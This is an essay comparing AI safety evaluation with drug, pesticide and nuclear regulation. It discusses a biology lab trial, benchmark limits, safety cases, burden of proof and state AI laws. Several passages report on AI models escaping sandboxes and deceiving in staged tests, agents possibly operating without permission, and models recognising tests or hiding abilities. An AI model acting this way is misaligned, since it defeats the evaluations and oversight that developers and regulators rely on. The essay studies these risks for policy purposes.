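| Cyberattack | Software flaws found and exploited | Earlier models | Real targets with defenders |
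| Loss of control | Escapes and deception in staged situations | Earlier models | Whether the model acts the same way in real use, and whether anyone stops it |
| Automated AI research | How fast models improve | The developer's own earlier pace | Whether faster research produces something dangerous before safeguards are ready |

### From test scores to harm

Cybersecurity tests come closest to real-world misuse, because finding and exploiting a software flaw are steps in an actual attack. Testers can also check the results mechanically, since an exploit either works or fails. In one test, models try to rediscover flaws that people have already cataloged. Mythos 5.2, the version of Anthropic's newest model with looser safeguards, scored 89.6 percent, up from 78.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On another test, CyScenarioBench, the score rose from 61.7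 to 76.3 percent.

A regulator could not use CyScenarioBench to compare companies, because each company's scores come from different tasks. Both results also compare a model with its predecessor, and neither shows how much more damage an attacker could do to a defended network with the model than without it.

To study loss of control, testers watch for behavior such as escaping from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that the new model was less likely to escape in controlled tests. To do harm, a model would have to escape in real use, avoid notice and then do something damaging. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that some agents already at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate without the company's permission.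 METR called this exercise a pilot.

Faster AI research does no direct harm, but it could bring dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them, so testers try to measure the speed-up. METR spent 11 weeks studying it at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

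A drug reviewer would be uneasy about a range that starts so close to no effect, and would also want to see the data. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

People who accept similar evidence still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed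 its threshold either.

Outsiders can nevertheless do something close to an adequacy review. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence in the company's report "inadequate to establish this." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

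### A randomized trial in a biology laboratory

Most tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon take place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent to a drug trial, an experiment run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

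Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the laboratory methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Five tasks together modeled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus not known to cause disease. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and the amount of RNA in a sample.

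Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew the cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

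Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Its lead in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among people who attended regularly. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

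After the trial, the researchers pooled the results in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but the trial could not rule out that it had no effect, or that it more than doubled the chance of success.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group had a lower opinion of the models in the eighth week than in the second. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task.

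### How an FDA reviewer would judge the trial

An FDA reviewer would recognize much of the design. Hong and colleagues registered their plan before the participants started, used an independent statistician to assign the groups, and counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Participants knew whether they had AI, but a machine counted the living cells, so enthusiasm could do little to affect the score.

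After the laboratory work had ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, and the reviewer would ask about this change. They lowered it because the materials they had supplied made the original target too hard to reach. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new target to favor one side. The FDA would still want to see the results under the old target.

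The low number of people who succeeded is a bigger problem. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They calculated afterward that, because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

The trial also tested whether AI improves performance, which is not the question a safety regulator would ask. Failing to find an improvement does not show that there isn't one. For the heart-rhythm risk, FDA instead asks a company to rule out an effect larger than a stated size. If AI made no difference and 6.6 percent of each group succeeded, as in the internet group, a trial would need about 1,200 people, eight times as many as took part, to have a 90 percent chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate.

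A reviewer would then ask whether the participants resembled the people who might cause harm. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, could not study at home, and in 40 percent of cases never showed the model a photograph of their work. Someone determined to make a weapon might work for years and get much better at using the models. But the trial also supplied a working laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. An attacker would have none of this help. The trial could therefore understate or overstate the risk, and nobody knows which error is larger.

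The final problem is that AI models change quickly. When the trial began, participants used models such as Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had already released newer models. A drug company that changes its product can sometimes run a small "bridging" study to show that the old results still apply. An AI developer would find that difficult. The obvious way to link old and new models is to compare their benchmark scores, but Hong and colleagues found that models with strong scores did not help novices much in the laboratory, so a newer model's higher score does not show how a new trial would turn out.

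The FDA would probably accept this as a good trial of mid-2025 models used by novices, but not as proof that a current model is safe. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments place too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from instructions. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The trial partly supports this view. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half the internet group managed it. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA and producing the virus.

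### The decision about Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new weapon. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

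The company relied partly on an exercise in which experts used the model for up to 16 hours. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another involved rare-earth elements. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, none of the teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and analyzing data but was often wrong about which ideas were new and which details mattered.

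Other results were less comforting. The graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without Mythos 5.2. The estimate for Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model, was 8.4 days. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other scenario, said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

An FDA reviewer would object that nobody did the work without the model. The 15-day figure is the graders' guess, and the participants were guessing about themselves. A second group of experts working without Mythos 5.2 would have provided a real comparison, although finding enough specialists would be hard.

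Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have met the threshold. The FDA asks for a trial's objectives and method of analysis in advance so that a company can't decide what counts as success after seeing the results. If a developer never says what result would change its conclusion, the time saved can grow from 8.4 days to 15 without forcing a decision.

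He also doubts that the method would warn of a sudden jump. By his account, the results have improved a little with each model, but one day somebody will find a way around the weaknesses that hold the models back. Poor judgment seems to have been the main weakness in this exercise. If a new training method or a skilled user fixed it, everything else the model does well could become useful at once, even though earlier scores had shown only gradual progress.

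### How test scores can mislead

A model's score depends partly on how hard the tester tries. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on the benchmark of that name, shows that one model answered 56.8 percent of the questions correctly by reasoning alone and 64.7 percent with web search and the ability to run code. Testers can also allow more computing time, retrain the model to stop refusing, or bring in people who know how to question it.

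A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability being tested or that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out. EPA guards against inadequate animal studies by requiring a top dose high enough for a meaningful test of toxicity, and an AI regulator could similarly require a minimum effort. It might ask developers to keep giving the model more tools and computing time until its score stops rising, and to report every score along the way.

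Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set of 2,500 difficult questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2 percent by November 2026, though part of the increase came from its use of tools. Even a model that answers every question correctly may score below 100 percent, because some of the official answers may be wrong. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published studies contradicted the official answers to about 29 percent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

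A developer can argue that a model is safe because it fails a test of a skill an attacker would need. Once the model passes, the test no longer supports that argument, and the developer has to rely on its safeguards or on expert judgment. The tests for automated research seem to have reached this point. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, observed that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to be informative.

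Test questions also leak onto the internet. *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another of its models read the transcripts. If the tested model appeared to have looked up an answer, Anthropic marked the answer wrong. This catches answers looked up during the test but not answers the model saw in training. Leaks are less worrying when they make a model look more capable, because a regulator would then be too cautious. But if the prompts in a refusal test leak, a developer could train its model on them, even by accident, and make it look safer than it is.

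Finally, models can sometimes tell a test from real use, so good behavior in a test may not continue after release.

Benchmarks also have more ordinary faults. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only about 16 percent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. An FDA reviewer would send back a drug trial that omitted its margin of error, and a regulator could quickly fix this fault in AI testing by requiring one. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

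### What a perfect score can rule out

Suppose a developer sends its model 10,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the model would comply with about 300,000 of every billion such requests from users.

At the same rate of 3 in 10,000, a user who tried 1,000 times would have a 26 percent chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts were independent.

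A larger test would help, and AI developers can afford much larger ones than drug companies can. To rule out a failure rate above ten in a billion, a developer would need 300 million requests without a failure, which is more than the number of patients any drug company could recruit. If each request had 200 tokens (short pieces of text) and each answer had 500, the requests and answers would cost about $6.5 million at Anthropic's list prices for Fable 5.2, plus the cost of grading the answers.

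But the calculation holds only if the requests resemble those that real users will send, which is much harder to arrange than a large number of requests. A developer that wrote 100 requests and had a computer reword each one 100 times might learn little more than it would from the original 100. And unlike patients taking a drug, people who want to misuse a model will look for whatever the test left out.

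A test can also cover the wrong part of the system. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The filters' test results did not apply to any of these exchanges.

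### When a regulator accepts accuracy instead of benefit

FDA's record with AI shows that when a regulator accepts a convenient measurement, effects on patients can go largely unstudied. The agency has cleared many AI tools for medical use, such as software that looks for signs of disease in scans. Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on all 1,357 devices that FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results. Only three devices, or 0.2 percent, had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

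Part of the explanation is that the FDA applies different rules to devices than to drugs. The maker of a new device can often get clearance by showing that the device is similar enough to one already on the market. For software that reads scans, the evidence usually concerns accuracy, such as how often the software agrees with expert radiologists. Lunde also blames poor financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials in several hospitals.

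The 1,354 devices may still be useful. Companies may have evidence they never registered or published, and software that sharpens an image doesn't need a trial that measures deaths. But an accurate device doesn't necessarily help patients. In 1998, FDA first approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and most American screening clinics came to use it. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms and found that radiologists were no more accurate with the software than without it. The software could find cancers, but it also marked so many harmless spots that doctors learned to ignore most of them.

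An AI regulator could repeat this mistake with refusal rates and benchmark scores, which are cheap to measure and easy to compare. If a good score were enough for approval, developers would focus on raising the score and have little commercial reason to pay for something like the laboratory trial. Over the years, the agency would collect thousands of scores and still not know whether any of them predicted harm.

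### A required-test table for AI

A table like EPA's for pesticides could already include some tests that developers or outside researchers have run on frontier models, but nobody could complete it.

| Risk | Required for every frontier model | Required if the first results cause concern | Result that would block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Virology questions, and refusal tests by skilled attackers | A laboratory trial with the current model | Empty |
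| Cyberattack | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Attacks on a realistic, defended network | Empty |
| Loss of control | Attempts to escape or deceive in staged tasks | A study of what the developer's own agents have done | Empty |
| Automated AI research | Research tasks with clear answers, though models now do too well on many of them | An outside estimate of how much AI speeds up research | Empty |
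| Dangers nobody has thought of | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The second column is the easiest to fill. The third can be filled, but slowly, and a regulator would have to decide what counts as concern. EPA uses a fixed toxic dose to decide when a pesticide needs more tests on honey bees. An AI regulator could also pick a number, such as the average virologist's score, but it would have little evidence that the danger starts at that score.

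The last column is empty because nobody has agreed on how much added risk is acceptable, or on how to convert a test score into risk. Developers have their own thresholds, such as CB-2, but these describe in words what a model must not be able to do and don't specify a test result.

Regulators have filled gaps like this with conventions before, such as EPA's safety factors. An AI regulator could assume that attackers will get considerably more out of a model than its testers did, and require a safety margin for the difference. Margins are easier to set for chemicals, though, because toxicologists can usually assume that a smaller dose does less harm. A model's abilities may improve suddenly, so a margin that was generous for one model could be too small for the next.

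### A safety case for AI

The alternative is to let the developer make its own argument, as the NRC does for new reactor designs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller ones, and supports each with tests, calculations or experience, so that reviewers can challenge the weakest claim.

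The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, already looks much like this. It makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also claims that safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

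An NRC reviewer would notice that the claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" instead of frequencies. The NRC might not reject them for this, because it now accepts some arguments without a full set of probabilities. But claims in words are hard to combine. If three independent safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, all three fail together once in 1,000 times, but a reviewer can't calculate that rate if each safeguard is described only as "somewhat unlikely" to fail.

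The claims may not be independent either. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, Anthropic could be wrong about both what the models can do and how they tend to behave, because both conclusions rest on tests. One cause would then undermine several parts of the argument, as one flood disabled the backup generators at Fukushima. A good safety case would list such shared causes and show how much of the argument would still hold if each one occurred.

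It would also have to show that the safeguards are running. The gap in Anthropic's biology filters lasted eleven months, and a test of the filters themselves would not have found it. Nuclear plants deal with this through inspections and regular tests of the installed equipment. AI developers could do the same by sending dangerous requests through every route to the model, including routes that only staff and contractors use.

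An AI developer would find some of the NRC's three requirements for new reactor designs harder to meet than others. Testing filters and monitoring systems separately could go a long way toward showing that each safety feature works. Hiring people to attack the whole system could provide some evidence of whether the features work together.

AI developers have almost no data yet for judging whether their analytical tools are reliable. NuScale could check its computer code against a scale model of its reactor. An AI developer would have to use its tests to predict how often a model will misbehave in real use, release the model to a limited group, and compare the prediction with what happened. That could work for common failures, because developers can record millions of conversations. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, they would have to show that it would have the same causes as the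 common failures.

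## Who must prove safety, and what happens when the evidence falls short

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if that evidence is inconclusive. The same side usually bears both burdens, but a law can split them. The 1938 drug law required companies to produce safety tests, but if the FDA didn't reach a decision in time, the company could sell the drug.

Who must prove safety matters only when tests don't give a clear answer, and for AI they often don't. For example, the biology laboratory trial's results were consistent both with AI models giving novices no help and with the models more than doubling their chance of success. A developer that had to prove its model gave little help would lose on that evidence. The government would probably also lose on it if it used the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, because the commerce secretary would have to show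 that a catastrophe was imminent.

### How silence came to mean no

Under the 1938 law, FDA had 60 days, which it could extend to 180, to stop an application from taking effect. To do so, it had to offer a hearing and find that the drug was unsafe, the tests were inadequate or there was too little information. FDA could already judge whether testing was good enough, but if an overworked reviewer did not act before the deadline, the application took effect automatically.

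In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a physician who had just joined FDA, reviewed the application and thought the safety evidence was thin. She told Merrell several times that the application was incomplete, and each time the company resubmitted it, the 60-day review period started again. In early 1961, she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients taking the drug, and she asked Merrell for more data. Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe malformations in babies. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, few of them in the United States.

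The old law gave Kelsey enough power to stop thalidomide, but the outcome depended heavily on her stubbornness as a reviewer. The law barely controlled drug research, and Merrell had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for supposed research.

The thalidomide story revived Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill, which had dealt largely with high prices. In October 1962, Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until FDA approved it. FDA has 180 days to approve an application or offer a hearing, but if it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market.

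Suppose FDA receives 100 applications, five of them for dangerous drugs, and has time to review only 80. If the other 20 are typical, one is for a dangerous drug and 19 are for safe ones. The 1938 rule lets all 20 go on sale, while the 1962 rule keeps them off the market until FDA approves them. Which rule is better depends on how much harm the dangerous drug would do and how long patients would wait for the safe ones.

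### Drugs that need another try

FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough for a full review, and can refuse to file one that is not.

If FDA decides against approving an application, it sends a complete response letter. The letter lists the problems and usually recommends how to fix them, as when FDA suggested a 9,000-patient study of solithromycin. The company can submit more evidence, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing. If it does nothing for a year, FDA can treat the application as withdrawn.

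Leonard Sacks and colleagues (2014), then at FDA, studied 302 new drugs that companies first submitted for approval between 2000 and 2012. FDA approved half of them (151) on the first try. It later approved another 71, with a median delay of 435 days, and had not approved the other 80 by the end of the study.

Among the 151 that failed at first, about 16 percent left doubt about the right dose, and about 13 percent measured an outcome that did not adequately reflect a benefit to patients. Both problems limited what the trials could show, and an inspector who checked only whether the results were true would have missed them.

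| Problem in the first application | Approved later (71 drugs) | Not approved (80 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 52% | 54% |
| Effectiveness | 39% | 76% |

Safety problems were about equally common in both groups. One likely reason is that a company can often settle a safety question by testing the drug in more patients or narrowing its label, whereas more testing can't get a drug approved if it doesn't work. The study can't show how many of the 80 drugs would have helped patients, or whether the further tests were worth the delay.

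Until recently, outsiders rarely saw FDA's rejection letters. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of them with the companies' press releases and found that the press releases included only about 14 percent of FDA's statements. In July 2025, FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had later approved. That September it published 89 more and promised to publish new ones promptly. Rival companies can now see which weaknesses led FDA to reject an application. AI developers could learn from similar letters about AI models, although an agency would have to remove details that might help someone build a weapon.

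### An application with too little in it

The NRC can also refuse an applicant that doesn't answer its questions. In March 2020, the company Oklo applied to build Aurora, a small reactor in Idaho that would not be cooled by water. Oklo's chairman at the time was Sam Altman, who three years later asked Congress to license AI developers.

The NRC accepted the application for review in June 2020, then repeatedly asked how Oklo had chosen the worst accident the plant had to withstand and how it had decided which equipment mattered for safety. In January 2022 the agency denied the application, citing "significant information gaps" on both subjects. It did not find that Aurora was dangerous, and it left Oklo free to apply again.

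Oklo went back to early discussions with the NRC and enlarged the planned reactor from 1.5 megawatts to 75. It broke ground in Idaho in September 2025. By then the Department of Energy had chosen the project for a pilot program in which it, rather than the NRC, authorizes reactors. Requiring applicants to prove safety is therefore less of an obstacle if they can take their project to another agency. An AI law would have the same weakness if a developer refused by one department could get permission from another.

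### The same agency with and without the burden

A pesticide company carries the burden of proof for as long as it sells the product. If EPA wants to cancel a registration and the company asks for a hearing, EPA must first present a case for cancellation, supported by some evidence. The company then has to persuade the agency that the pesticide should stay on the market, and it loses if the evidence as a whole is inconclusive.

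EPA can also order a company to do new studies on a registered pesticide, and suspend the registration if the company doesn't deliver them. In 2013, it ordered more than 20 studies of DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions. One of them, due in January 2016, was meant to show how the chemical affected the thyroid in adults and in developing young. The maker, AMVAC, didn't submit it until August 2022, four months after EPA threatened a suspension.

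EPA used the results to estimate that some pregnant workers could receive 4 to 20 times the dose it considered safe for the fetus. In August 2024, it issued its first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years. AMVAC had carried the burden of proof throughout, but EPA didn't use its power to act sooner, and farmers went on using DCPA for more than eight years after the thyroid study was due.

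EPA had much weaker powers over industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Until Congress amended the act in 2016, EPA generally had to write a formal rule to require tests. It first had to find that existing data were insufficient, and that either the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or companies made it in large quantities with substantial exposure. As a result, EPA often needed evidence of a chemical's risk before it could require companies to test for it.

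| | Pesticides | Industrial chemicals before 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Before a new product goes on sale | Company submits required studies and waits for EPA to register it | Company gives EPA 90 days' notice, with no standard set of tests |
| If EPA wants more tests | EPA orders them | EPA usually has to justify them in a formal rule |
| If the evidence is unclear | Company can lose its registration | Chemical usually stays on sale |

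In 2005, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were already on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. EPA told GAO that a testing rule could take two to ten years to finish. Only about 15 percent of notices for new chemicals included any health or safety tests.

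EPA ran both programs at the same time, so a lack of toxicologists can't easily explain why it got a long list of studies for one product and almost none for another. The legal rules probably explain much of the difference.

But they don't explain all of it. Pesticides are poisons that people spray on food, so Congress and the public had more reason to demand tests. There were also far fewer pesticides than industrial chemicals, of which EPA inherited tens of thousands at once. GAO's count leaves out tests that companies agreed to do voluntarily, including those in a late-1990s program that covered more than 2,000 widely used chemicals. The comparison also measures only how much testing took place, not how many illnesses the extra tests prevented or whether they were worth the cost.

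The chemicals program is a warning about AI laws that let an agency order tests only after it has shown that a model may be dangerous. A developer usually knows much more than the government about an unreleased model, as chemical companies did about new chemicals. In 2016, Congress gave EPA power to order many tests without first finding a risk, and required it to reach a decision on each new chemical before production could begin.

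### Approval with tests still owed

An agency can also let a company start selling a product before finishing all the tests. This has a mixed record for drugs and pesticides, but it is attractive for AI because it would avoid a long delay.

Congress created conditional approval for pesticides in 1978. For a new active ingredient, EPA must find that the company hasn't had enough time to produce the missing data, that the pesticide won't cause unreasonable harm in the meantime, and that its use is in the public interest. In 2013, GAO found that EPA could not say how many conditional approvals it had granted, partly because its staff had also described other kinds of approval as conditional. EPA also had no reliable system for tracking whether companies had submitted the missing studies on time.

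In 2015, EPA conditionally approved a product containing nanosilver, tiny particles of silver that kill microbes in plastics and textiles. EPA reasoned that the product used less silver than older ones, so it would reduce the amount reaching the environment. This assumed that manufacturers would switch from the older products and wouldn't also add the new one to goods that had never contained silver. In 2017, a federal appeals court canceled the approval because it found no adequate evidence for these assumptions, without deciding that nanosilver was unsafe.

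FDA's nearest equivalent is accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992 for serious diseases. A company can get approval by showing that a drug changes something likely to predict a benefit, such as tumor size, then do another trial to confirm that patients are better off. In 2022, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished trials, and that about a third of the 104 were behind schedule.

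A drug may stay on sale for years even after a trial finds that it doesn't work. FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a larger trial found that Makena didn't work. FDA proposed to withdraw approval in 2020, but the maker asked for a hearing, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

A company has a financial incentive to finish safety tests quickly if it needs them to start selling a product, but to delay them if the product is already on sale. Suppose, using invented figures, that a product would earn $300 million a year and a further test has a 20 percent chance of keeping it off the market for good. If the company needs the test for approval, postponing it by a year costs an average of $240 million, because the product has an 80 percent chance of passing. If the product is already on sale, postponing the test by a year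 brings in an extra $60 million on average, because the company keeps the earnings it might have lost.

But drug companies make most of their money from new products, Carpenter and Ezell point out, so they want the regulator to think well of them when they apply again. This incentive has a limited effect. Steven Woloshin and colleagues (2017) followed 614 studies that companies owed the regulator on drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, about a fifth had not started and just over half were complete.

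Conditional approval could be even weaker for AI. A developer could earn most of a model's lifetime revenue before the missing test was due, so the threat of losing approval would give it little reason to finish the test. A regulator could set deadlines of weeks, or refuse to consider the developer's next model until it received the overdue test. Congress made a similar change for drugs in 2022, when it allowed FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before granting accelerated approval.

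### What courts check

A company that loses before an agency can go to court. Judges ask whether the agency followed the law, considered the important evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, but they don't usually repeat the scientific review. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said judges should be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Courts have since become less willing to accept agencies' readings of the law, especially after the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, but that decision largely preserved deference on factual questions.

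What courts look for when they review an agency's decision depends on who had the burden of proof. When FDA refuses to approve a drug, judges ask whether the agency reasonably found the company's evidence insufficient. EPA had a harder task when it banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, because the chemicals law required the agency to justify the ban. EPA had worked on the ban for ten years, and asbestos was among the substances best known to kill people. But in 1991 an appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because EPA had not shown that a less burdensome rule would fail.

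An agency that refuses a product for lack of evidence can still lose in court. FDA can deny a company a hearing if the company's evidence raises no real factual dispute. But in August 2025, an appeals court ruled that FDA had wrongly denied a hearing to Vanda, the maker of tradipitant, on its application to sell a different drug as a treatment for jet lag. The court found that FDA had not properly addressed the evidence from Vanda's experts.

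An agency's standards may also change while companies are preparing their applications. After FDA rejected applications for flavored e-cigarettes, the companies complained that it had misled them about the studies they needed. An appeals court agreed, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that FDA had not unlawfully changed its position. The ruling would help an AI regulator, which could hardly list every adequate test in advance. The regulator would still be wise to warn developers when its expectations changed.

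### What officials may judge under AI law

The California Legislature passed the first state law on frontier models, *SB 53* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

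The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer violates the law if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith;
- fails to report a serious safety incident;
- doesn't follow its own framework.

None of these lets an official punish a developer merely because its tests were weak. Suppose the developer from the earlier example wrote in its framework that it would test each model with 50 virology requests. If it ran them and reported the results honestly, it would have kept its promise. If it had promised testing by skilled attackers and then used the same 50 requests, it would face more legal risk, so the law may encourage developers to promise less. The attorney general could argue that a very vague framework wasn't a "compliant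 document", but that would be a complaint about how the framework described the tests rather than about the tests themselves.

In September 2026, an AI watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). SB 53 can handle this kind of violation because an official can check whether a document exists without knowing how to test a model. Later that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of incidents involving its models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can uncover poor testing, but SB 53 doesn't make poor testing a violation.

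Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to a California Legislature analysis. A California State Assembly analysis lists other changes, including the exemption for good-faith statements and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the general approach, arguing that rules written too early could lock in bad policy. It says California should therefore trust developers to design their own safety practices, require them to disclose evidence, and give officials ways to check their claims. On this view, SB 53 is a way to learn enough to write a stricter law later. But officials will learn less if developers can choose easy tests.

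Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely resembles California's law and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could probably require developers to describe their tests in much more detail, but the law gives it no clear power to reject those tests.

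The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further by forbidding large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Officials could have argued that a model was too dangerous to release, but they would have had to prove it in court. The final version dropped this ban.

Illinois added an outside audit requirement. The state House passed the law 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Some duties start on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit requirements do not take effect until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

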